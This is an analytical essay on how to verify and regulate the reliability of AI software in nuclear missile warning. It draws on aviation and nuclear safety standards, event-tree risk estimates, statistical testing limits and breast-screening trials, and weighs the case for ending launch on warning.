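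A more practical reply is to require less of the software. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, setting looser targets or giving up measurement, and found neither appealing. Littlewood and Strigini cited draft guidance for British nuclear plants under which designers could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so other safeguards had to provide any further risk reduction. Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

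In missile warning, an AI filter might be allowed one false alarm a year. Three years without a false alarm would be enough to verify that, a thousandth of the time needed to verify a rate of one in 1,000 years. But if the target for the whole chain is still one in 1,000 years, the radars and crews must catch 999 of every 1,000 false alarms from the filter. Showing that takes about 3,000 trials, and collecting that many of the filter's own false alarms at one a year would take 3,000 years. Testers would instead have to use substitute cases and assume that radars and crews do equally well on the filter's real mistakes.

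Testing parts separately always depends on an assumption about whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. Infrared and radar rely on different physics, which is a better reason to expect independent failures than using separate teams of programmers, unless one AI program interprets the data from both.

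Direct evidence of independence is also slow to collect. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Testers could watch them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

Testing each stage separately works better for missed detections. If a report must pass through a sensor, a program and an operator, the chance that it is lost along the way is at most the sum of the chances of losing it at each stage, whether or not the failures are independent. If each of the three stages misses at most 1% of launches, the whole chain misses at most 3%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies this standard bound to AI agents with several layers. The trials at each stage would still have to resemble an attack.

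### New guarantees for machine learning

Some researchers have recently tried to give machine learning the kind of certificate that the 1993 papers described as impossible. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. Testers then take known inputs, add random variations such as glare or sensor noise, and record the model's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. They fit a bell curve to those scores and use its tail to estimate how often the model would make a mistake.

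The method needs no access to the AI model's internal workings, and on small networks its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. That accuracy is little evidence that the method would be reliable at the failure rate of one in a billion that Levy and Perl use in their example, an automatic braking system for cars. The method extrapolates from the tail of a fitted curve, and Butler and Finelli warned that a model that fits moderate failure rates may not fit extremely low ones. Levy and Perl also use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error, but keeping that error below one in a billion with 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion samples.

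For missile warning, such a certificate could show that a filter stays reliable when a familiar kind of solar glare varies slightly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it would not cover deliberate attacks on the software or inputs outside the certified range, and that developers would need a new one after every material update. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) goes further by including uncertainty about operating conditions in its upper limit on risk. That helps where engineers can sample those conditions, as they can on public roads, but nobody has a sample of nuclear attacks from which to estimate that uncertainty.

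## The view that aviation and nuclear power standards can supply the assurance

The statistical obstacle to certifying missile warning software also exists for airliners and nuclear reactors, yet regulators approve both. They set a limit on the risk, then ask for evidence about how engineers built and checked the system and what happens if it fails. They don't require a flight computer to run for 100,000 years before it carries passengers. Some analysts think governments could regulate AI in missile warning the same way.

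### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, make this case for nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send launch orders. They consider promises of human control inadequate, because a person can approve a launch on the basis of false data. They want nuclear-armed states to agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then to quantify that aim. Their illustrative figure, which they do not derive, is a risk of accidental launch below one in ten million a year. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states just met it, the combined risk would be about one in 1.1 million a year.

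Their model is American reactor regulation. Regulators at first required particular safety features, such as redundant systems, without considering how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced estimates of those likelihoods, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a goal of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The commission explains this kind of rule with the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet. The regulator sets the height, and the skydiver can use a rip cord or an automatic device.

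Saltini and Pan value this flexibility because each state will probably use AI differently. They add that rigid rules about AI would be very hard to verify. But a numerical ceiling would also be hard to verify, because a rival could not check the calculation without seeing the secret system behind it.

To estimate the risk, engineers would draw an event tree, which starts with one fault and follows the safeguards that might stop it. In Saltini and Pan's example, the fault is that an AI system invents threat data. Other systems may correct the data, or operators may check the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data go into advice on whether to strike.

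Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI produces convincing false data once in ten years. Other systems fail to correct it one time in 1,000, officers then fail to catch it one time in 100, and a president who receives the warning orders a launch one time in ten. The yearly risk of a launch order from this fault is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in ten million, which uses up the whole allowance.

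An event tree is useful because engineers can measure some of its branches. If officers handled about 300 simulated false alarms without a mistake, that would show they let through fewer than 1%, whereas testing the ceiling directly would take 30 million years. But one safeguard can weaken another. If officers trusted the software so much that they caught only half of its errors, the risk would rise fiftyfold, to one in 200,000 a year. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods work poorly for human and organizational failures, which is one reason reactor regulators still require several layers of protection.

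The ceiling covers only mistaken launches, so a standard for warning would need a separate limit on missed detections.

Saltini and Pan accept that states may find they cannot calculate the risk with confidence, or that even one in ten million is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control guarantees little.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes who would assess the risks but proposes no numerical limit. Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices would write a common risk assessment. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. Assessors would measure how often AI models produce false content, how readily operators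 defer to the models and how well the models withstand cyberattack. The operators in these tests would be tired, distracted or under pressure, as they might be in a real crisis. Such tests could supply probabilities for the human branches of an event tree, which are among the hardest to estimate.

Governments are far from agreeing on any of this. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) call for safety standards and reliability testing, but find that states have not yet defined which actions must remain under human control.

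### What the civil standards require

The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation, where a failure that could destroy an aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion (10^−9) per flight hour. The figure appears in ARP4761, the industry's guide to safety assessment. Regulators derived the limit from accident records, which showed that failures of aircraft systems had caused roughly one serious accident in ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

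This limit applies to failures of aircraft systems. For the software inside them, engineers follow a separate standard, DO-178C, which has a development level for each degree of harm. (A fifth level, E, covers software whose failure would have no effect on safety.)

| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Equivalent for a system that is always on | DO-178C level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10^−9 | One in 114,000 years | A |
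| Hazardous | 10^−7 | One in 1,140 years | B |
| Major | 10^−5 | One in 11 years | C |
| Minor | 10^−3, as a guide | One in six weeks | D |

The levels in DO-178C determine how much evidence the developer must provide about the development process, and none of them assigns the software a failure probability. Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out, but software fails when an input reaches a mistake that was there from the start. Level D has 26 objectives and level A has 71. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and test the result. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

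Meeting level A therefore does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators accept the development evidence in place of a measurement that nobody could make. The best argument for doing so is the safety record of the resulting aircraft. However, that record comes mostly from hand-written programs working alongside pilots and backup systems, so it is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a learned missile classifier.

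IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numerical limits for each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that works continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an airbag, it limits the chance of failure each time the equipment is needed. In missile warning, a false alarm can happen at any hour, so it resembles a failure in continuous operation, while a missed detection can happen only when there is a launch, so it resembles a failure on demand. The table converts the hourly limits into false alarm rates, and the on-demand limits listed in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) into missed-detection rates.

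| Level | Failures per hour | As a false alarm rate | Failures on demand | As a detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | One in 11,400 to 114,000 years | 0.001% to 0.01% | 99.99% to 99.999% |
| SIL 3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | One in 1,140 to 11,400 years | 0.01% to 0.1% | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| SIL 2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | One in 114 to 1,140 years | 0.1% to 1% | 99% to 99.9% |
| SIL 1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | One in 11 to 114 years | 1% to 10% | 90% to 99% |

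A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 years would fall within SIL 2. One threat assessment conference a year is about 10^−4 per hour, which is too frequent even for SIL 1 and about 114,000 times aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. But officers can still dismiss the warning at that stage, so a conference is not itself a catastrophic failure. The appropriate limit for false alarms at each stage depends on how many safeguards remain after it. Saltini and Pan's ceiling applies after all the safeguards and is about 10^−11 per hour, nearly 90 times stricter than the aviation limit.

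The nuclear counterparts of these rules are IEC 61513, which covers a reactor's safety control systems as a whole, and IEC 60880, which covers the software for the most important functions, such as emergency shutdown. Like DO-178C, IEC 60880 relies mainly on evidence about how the software was developed. The draft British limit for reactor software is one failure in 10,000 demands. If it applied to a warning program, the developers could claim at most 99.99% detection, however carefully they had worked.

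When readings are ambiguous, a reactor's protection system can shut it down, which costs money but usually does little harm. Engineers can therefore accept more false shutdowns to reduce the chance of missing a real emergency. Designers of missile warning lack this option because neither raising an alarm nor withholding one is a safe default.

### Why learned software does not fit

All these software standards assume that engineers first decide what a program should do and then check that the code does it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this assumption fails for machine learning. The intended behavior comes from training examples instead of written requirements. People cannot interpret the individual numbers inside a neural network, so developers cannot trace a requirement to the part of the program that meets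 it. Code coverage is also no longer a meaningful measure, because every input exercises all of the network to some degree and a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

The archive of past tracks is in effect the specification for a missile warning filter. If the archive contains no launches of a new missile, the specification has a gap that nobody will find by reading the code. The specification also changes each time developers retrain the filter on new data.

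The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to fill the gap with "learning assurance", which means checking the data and the training process as well as the finished program. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must show that their data represent the conditions of use, test the model on independent data, and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs. The version that goes into service stays fixed, and any change to the platform it runs on requires a new analysis.

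No data exist from a nuclear attack, so a developer of warning software would have to either simulate one or exclude it from the conditions the software is certified for, which would defeat the purpose.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the industry's draft standard for machine learning emphasizes the development process too much. It wants evidence about the trained model itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. A buyer would learn more about the product from this evidence. But for very rare errors, regulators would again face the problem of measuring them, which process evidence lets them avoid.

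### The state of the rules in late 2026

That draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is behind schedule. In August 2025 the two industry bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026, and supporting documents due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

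EASA also plans to exclude levels A and B at first. It published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

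EASA (2026) has released draft guidance on more advanced automation, including operations with no human present. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

The uses that have advanced furthest are modest. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, agreed with the FAA on how to show that a small neural network meets airworthiness rules. The network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it, and the FAA treated it as level D. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown that machine learning can fit conventional processes up to level C for a few uses, such as recognizing runway signs. Above that level, standard verification methods are not enough.

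By analogy, a filter that labels missile tracks but doesn't hide any from operators might fit level C or D, if crews and other sensors could catch its mistakes. A program that could send a false warning to the president on its own would belong at level A, for which aviation has no agreed guidance on machine learning.

Nuclear power does not offer a ready-made alternative. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in September 2024, but these are advice, not a standard that a developer could certify safety software against.

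### Weakened limits and deliberate attacks

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, believe AI companies and defense bodies are replacing established risk limits with looser tests of their own. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought technical experts should estimate a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life.

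One of Khlaaf and Myers West's examples is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose AI models for defense. It ended with the creation of a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also object to judging military AI by general benchmarks, whereas aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against the requirements for its use and have no test for vehicles in general. They don't accept average human performance as the safety limit either, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

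Most of their evidence concerns general-purpose models for intelligence and targeting, including those Israel used in Gaza. It doesn't show that anyone has weakened the limits for missile warning, where the best-documented program is a narrow filter. Their argument about who should set the limit still applies to such a filter. Northrop Grumman can measure how many false tracks its software removes, but public officials should decide how many missed launches to accept in return.

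Another objection is that civil standards are too weak for missile warning because they mostly treat failures as accidents, whereas an enemy would search for the kind of launch that the software misses. Suppose a classifier detects 99.99% of a realistic mix of launches, which is enough for SIL 4. If the other 0.01% share a feature that an enemy can copy, such as an unusual trajectory, the enemy could give every missile that feature. The detection probability in the attack would then be close to zero, even though the certified figure was correct for ordinary launches.

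Aviation regulators consider some hostile acts. In its 2024 guidance, EASA tells organizations to consider data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and "sponge" inputs, which slow a program down. Both matter for missile warning, where a delay of minutes can amount to a missed detection. But protecting the software from tampering would not stop an enemy from building decoys or missiles that fool it.

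### Safety cases and backup systems

A safety case is one way to include an enemy in the assessment. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. For a missile warning filter, the main claim might be that the filter causes at most one extra threat assessment conference in 1,000 years and loses at most one launch in 1,000. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support the main claim, for example that the test data include every known type of missile and that operators still examine the tracks the filter marks as doubtful.

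Reviewers can then add "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. For example, an enemy might disguise a launch as an industrial fire. The developer would have to produce evidence against that possibility or state that the claim does not cover it, so a commander would at least know which attacks the error rates left out.

A safety case is meant to show that a system meets a risk target that has already been set. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize Google DeepMind for treating safety cases as a source of such targets. If nobody knows how a filter would handle hundreds of missiles at once, writing a safety case will expose that gap but not fill it. Developers would also need to revise the safety case each time they retrained the model.

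Backup systems offer more direct protection. EASA expects that developers will be unable to fully explain or check some learned models. For these, it suggests monitoring the model's output and switching to a traditional system if something looks wrong. Engineers can build the backup by conventional methods, so safety does not rest entirely on the learned model. But EASA does not let a backup compensate for gaps in information security, so developers would still have to protect against attackers separately.

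The legacy software could serve as the backup in missile warning, but it can guarantee protection against either the AI's false alarms or its missed detections, not both. If the system sounds an alarm only when both programs agree, the AI cannot add false alarms, but it can block a real warning that the legacy software would have given. If either program can sound the alarm, the AI cannot add missed detections, but its false alarms add to those of the legacy software. If each program gave one false alarm in 19 years, always at different times, the pair would give one about every nine and a half years.

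Designers could use different rules at different stages. At the first stage, where a false track wastes only a little of an operator's time, either the AI or the legacy software could put a track on the screen. Before a warning reached the president, the legacy software and a radar would both have to confirm it. An AI error alone could then neither keep a launch off operators' screens nor send the president a false warning. But if only the AI detected a launch, operators would see the track and the president would not be warned, so the president would gain little from the AI's greater sensitivity.

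## The view that AI need only do better than present systems and analysts

Aviation and reactor regulators set a fixed limit on risk, regardless of how well existing equipment has performed. A more permissive view is that AI only has to do better than the systems and analysts already in use. Missile warning already depends on old software and on crews who get tired and distracted, and both make mistakes. If an AI tool makes fewer, refusing it until someone proves that it almost never errs means accepting more mistakes in the meantime.

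Official support for AI in warning relies on this reasoning, though officials seldom state it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI, recommended in 2021 that only humans should authorize the use of nuclear weapons. A footnote to that recommendation, in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, says that AI "should assist" with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors. The commissioners hoped that AI would check detections made by a single sensor and "potentially eliminate false detections", but they gave no error rates for warning systems with or without AI. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) likewise recommends steps to promote the "risk-reducing benefits" of AI while limiting its dangers.

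Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests, for example, that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or notice a failing sensor's odd readings before a crew mistakes them for an attack. Agahi also warns that software may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

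The baseline for this comparison is changing. Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI is already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. If so, the next tool may have to outperform an earlier AI tool rather than hand-written software.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also weighs costs and benefits, but doesn't argue that beating the present system is enough. He thinks an application is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if businesses are pursuing something similar, and if people have time to review the output. It also helps if the output can be checked against a clear ground truth, if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if someone can contain the worst failures. Lin says these conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should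 look at how many are present instead of combining them into a score.

A filter for false tracks does fairly well on Lin's list, because each track either came from a missile or didn't, and operators can switch the filter off. A program that combined data from every sensor and reported to the president whether an attack was under way would do badly, even if it made fewer errors than the officers it replaced.

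### What the false-track trial measured

The best public evidence that AI can improve on present practice comes from Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for each real one. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software could cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real events. At that rate, operators would examine about 43 tracks a day instead of 217.

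Sodders doesn't say how many real events there were, so it is unclear how much the filter's perfect record on them proves. If real tracks appeared in the usual proportion of one to 1,200, a set of 100,000 tracks would contain about 83 real ones. Keeping all 83 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the filter loses fewer than 3.6% of launches. If the developers had added launches until half the tracks were real, keeping every real one would lower that limit to 0.006%.

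The 80% is also a cut in crews' work rather than in false alarms, because crews already dismiss nearly all false tracks themselves. To show that the filter makes warning more accurate, the Space Force would need to show that crews using it release fewer false reports, or miss fewer launches, than crews without it.

Public accounts differ on whether crews would still see the doubtful tracks. Sodders describes a program that reduces the false events "presented to operators", and a filter that hides tracks can by itself cause a real launch to be missed. Northrop told C4ISRNET that the software only labels them. If so, its effect depends on the operator, and testing the software alone cannot measure it.

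### Designing a fair comparison

The simplest fair test is to run both systems on the same recorded events. Otherwise, one may score better only because it was tested in a month with clearer skies or launches that were easier to detect.

The recordings also need labels from an independent source. If the labels came from the legacy system and its crews, any launch they missed would count as a false alarm when an AI correctly reported it, so no AI could appear better than they are at detection. Testers should establish what happened from other evidence, such as test-range records, public announcements and separate sensors. Experts who settle the unclear cases should not know which system reported them, because they might favor the one they already trust.

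The legacy system would also catch more launches if engineers lowered its threshold and accepted more false alarms. Testers should therefore set the AI's threshold so that both systems have the same false alarm rate before comparing detections. They can then match the detection rates and compare false alarms.

Medical researchers have done this on a large scale. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared AI with radiologists on 249,402 Danish breast screenings, which included 2,033 cancers. When the AI's threshold was set so that it cleared the same share of healthy women as the first radiologists to read the images, it found 1,273 of the cancers and those radiologists found 1,291.

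After tests on recordings, the AI can run beside the live system for some months with no authority. The crew should not see its output in this phase, so that their reports show what they would have done without it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists likewise read each image without seeing the AI's result. The Space Force has also run new warning software alongside legacy systems. *Space Systems Command Completes Key Software Upgrade for OPIR Monitoring at FORGE* (Oxford, 2024) reports a trial of the FORGE ground software on real events, but gives no error counts for FORGE or the legacy systems.

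Six months of parallel running would yield about 39,000 tracks by the Space Force's figures, but only about 32 real launches. That many tracks is plenty for comparing false tracks, but 32 launches is very few for comparing missed launches.

### Why only disagreements count

Only launches that one system catches and the other misses can show which system is better. Statisticians use McNemar's test for such data. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used it for the same Danish screening program.

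If the two systems were equally good, each would have an even chance of being right when they disagreed. Five disagreements in a row in the AI's favor could still be luck, because a run of five in either direction would have about a 6% chance. A run of six would have about a 3% chance, which passes the usual 5% test. If the AI is right in only some of the disagreements, testers need many more of them. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of passing that test.

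| Share of disagreements that the AI wins | Disagreements needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 75% | 30 |
| 67% | 70 |
| 60% | 195 |

Suppose the legacy system misses 2% of launches, the AI misses 1%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 3% of launches, and the AI would be right in two-thirds of those cases. Collecting the 70 disagreements needed to show that the AI misses fewer launches would take about 2,400 launches, or eight years at 300 a year. If the AI instead detected everything the legacy system detected, plus half of what it missed, 600 launches would be enough on average.

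The permissive standard can therefore be harder to verify than a fixed one. Showing that the same AI beats a legacy system with 98% detection would take roughly twice as many launches as showing that it meets a fixed requirement of 98%, because the legacy system's rate is uncertain too.

False alarms that reach senior officers are too rare for comparing the AI with the legacy system in a practical amount of time. If the legacy system gives one such alarm every 19 years, and the AI would have avoided every one without adding any of its own, it would take 114 years to observe six disagreements between them.

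### Comparing crews with crews

A commander acts on what the crew reports, so a test should compare the legacy system and its crew with the AI and its crew. The Air Force followed this principle with an earlier SBIRS ground system. A general quoted by Buckley Space Force Base said that one phase tested "total system readiness, to include trained operational crews".

A Swedish experiment on breast screening shows that testing software and people separately can mislead. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand had radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and then reread them with AI support after a six-week break.

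| Who read the mammograms | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in ordinary screening | 61% | 2% |
| Radiologists in the experiment, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Radiologists in the experiment, with AI | 75% | 14% |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% |

The radiologists' figures are for decisions made after discussion. With AI support, the radiologists moved toward the AI's threshold and cut their reading time by 38%. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. If the AI made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about three times in 1,000. The AI also spared many healthy women a false alarm, so whether it helped depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

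The first two rows show how people behave when targets are rare. The original radiologists, reading the same images in a program where well under 1% of women had cancer, missed about twice as many cancers as the radiologists in the experiment did without AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists in the experiment gradually realized how common cancer was in the set and unconsciously lowered their threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the readers were different people, but the original radiologists had biopsy histories and reports of symptoms, which should have helped them.

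Human attention also fades with time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, studying why radar operators missed submarines, found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them after about half an hour. Software does not get tired, which is probably the strongest point in favor of the permissive view.

People report targets less readily when targets are rare, so a simulator session with an attack in every shift would make warning crews look better at detection, and more prone to false alarms, than they are on an ordinary night. A fair test would place a few launches among many hours of routine tracks. A filter that removed 80% of false tracks would make real launches about five times as common among the tracks that remain, which might keep operators more alert. But real launches would be even rarer among the tracks the filter marked as doubtful, so operators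 would be more likely to overlook one there.

### A large trial in breast screening

Tests on recorded cases cannot fully show how people will use a tool in their daily work. To find out, researchers assign new cases to the old method or the new one and wait for the results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with about 106,000 Swedish women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a reading supported by AI, in which the system first chose whether one or two radiologists would read her images and marked suspicious areas for them.

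Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the higher detection did not come from a looser threshold. The trial compared whole screening procedures, including the people as well as the software, at a realistic base rate of about seven cancers per 1,000 women. It needed its full number of participants to show a clear difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that after the first 80,033 women, the difference in cancers found (6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without) narrowly missed statistical significance.

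The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that is about 82 women with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Part of the gain in detection may therefore come from tumors that would not have caused symptoms within two years.

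The trial also had to show only that AI support raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%, not that it lowered the rate. The result could rule out an increase above 18%. Such a margin can make sense in medicine if the new method saves scarce staff time. For missile warning, officials would have to decide openly whether to accept a filter that might miss 18% more launches in exchange for less work.

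Gommers and colleagues could count misses because an overlooked tumor usually grows until a doctor finds it, but a crew that overlooks a missile test may never find out. The trial also included roughly 775 women with cancer, whereas there are no nuclear missile attacks to use for a comparison. Missile warning is easier to study in one respect, because two crews can watch a replay of the same launch. The Swedish researchers could not both treat a woman and leave her untreated to see which reading was right.

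### What a better average can hide

Two systems with the same score can make different mistakes. In the Danish screenings, the AI and the radiologists found almost the same number of cancers, but the AI found more of the interval cancers (117 versus 39) and fewer of the cancers that screening had caught. Part of this difference arises because the radiologists' own readings helped decide which cancers screening caught. An AI tool with a better overall score may still miss launches that the old system would have reported.

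An AI's false alarms may also be harder for people to catch. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that legacy software sends a crew 100 false warnings in a decade and the crew stops 99% of them, so one gets through. An AI sends only 20, but they are so convincing, or the crew trusts the AI so much, that the crew stops only 90% of them, and two get through even though the AI made one-fifth as many errors.

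Lin's example is the alarm of November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live US warning computer. He thinks that an AI combining all the sensor data to decide whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce, so only someone who looked beyond those data could tell the difference. The legacy computers also reported an attack, so the example does not show that AI is worse than old software. The danger comes from letting software make the judgment that people made in 1979, and that operators made again when they rejected false alarms in 1980 and 1983.

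Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, adds that image classifiers make mistakes no person would. When researchers changed pictures so slightly that people hardly noticed, the software mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. The researchers caused these errors deliberately, so the results give little indication of how often a warning system would err by accident. However, an average error rate over past launches would not reveal such a weakness, and an enemy could look for it.

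Outsiders also cannot check whether AI beats the present system, because its error rates are mostly secret. Tamburrini quotes the disarmament researcher John Borrie, who wrote that without declassified information it is "difficult to assess the pros and cons" of AI in early warning. The Space Force has published its ratio of false tracks to real ones but no missed-detection rate. Officials could make the comparison in secret, but they may not know the present system's missed-detection rate either, since nobody counts launches that went unnoticed.

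Performance can get worse over time if each version is compared only with the one before. If developers retrain the software every year, and each version is allowed to miss up to 20% more launches than the last, then after five updates the system could miss about two and a half times as many as the original. To prevent this, testers would need to keep the original as the reference or add a fixed limit on missed launches.

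The most basic problem with this view is that present systems are a poor baseline. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, told Breaking Defense (2025) that self-driving cars have abundant real-world training data and still make occasional fatal mistakes. He considers that record "nowhere near reliable enough" for nuclear command and control, which needs "zero tolerance for failures". The present system does not meet that standard either, so his point does not justify keeping it over a better one, but it is a good reason not to rely on an alarm just because the system has improved. If attacks come once a century and AI halves the rate of false alarms from one every 19 years to one every 38, the chance that an alarm is false falls only from 84% to about 72%.

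## The view that no error rate justifies launching on warning

An alarm that is false 72% of the time is still worth having if it only sends bomber crews to their aircraft, but one that is false even 1% of the time would be dangerous if it could lead to a nuclear launch within minutes. Some critics therefore want to end launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has exploded. Phillips argues in *No Launch on Warning* that ending the practice would cut the risk of a purely accidental nuclear war almost to zero.

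### What an alarm sets in motion

In June 1980, false data twice led Strategic Air Command, which ran US bombers and land-based missiles, to order bomber crews to start their engines, and both times the crews later shut them down. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) called this prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and starting their engines does not commit them to an attack of their own. Commanders can recall bombers even in flight, but they cannot recall a missile after launch, and US missiles carry no self-destruct mechanism, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

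The acceptable false alarm rate therefore depends on what follows the alarm. Suppose officials will tolerate a 1% chance of a mistaken launch per century, or about one every 10,000 years. The table shows how many false alarms they could allow, and how long a system would have to run without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets that limit.

| Chance that a false alarm ends in a launch | Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Error-free record needed |
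|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | One a year | 3 years |
| 1 in 100 | One in 100 years | 300 years |
| 1 in 10 | One in 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| 1 in 3 | One in 3,300 years | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 2 | One in 5,000 years | 15,000 years |

Software that might prompt a president to launch could not qualify in any practical time, even if it were good enough, though software that only alerts crews could qualify after a short trial.

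Making a launch reversible would also loosen the limit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) suggests considering a system that could destroy missiles in flight after a mistaken launch. But an enemy who learned to trigger it could stop a genuine retaliation.

### Two proposals

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, wants the United States to remove launch on warning from its war plans and take its silo-based missiles off high alert, without waiting for Russia to do the same. Submarines could stay on alert, because an enemy cannot find them at sea and their crews are under no pressure to fire quickly. Maintenance workers would disable the silo missiles with the existing "safing" switch in each silo, which prevents the first-stage motor from igniting. In 1991 they disabled 450 older missiles this way in no more than two days.

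The group argues that launch on warning adds nothing that deterrence needs, so there is no reason to accept even a small risk of error. It doesn't claim that every conceivable risk is too high. It also distrusts low estimates of risk. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA managers put the chance of a catastrophic shuttle accident at about one in 100,000, but the program lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

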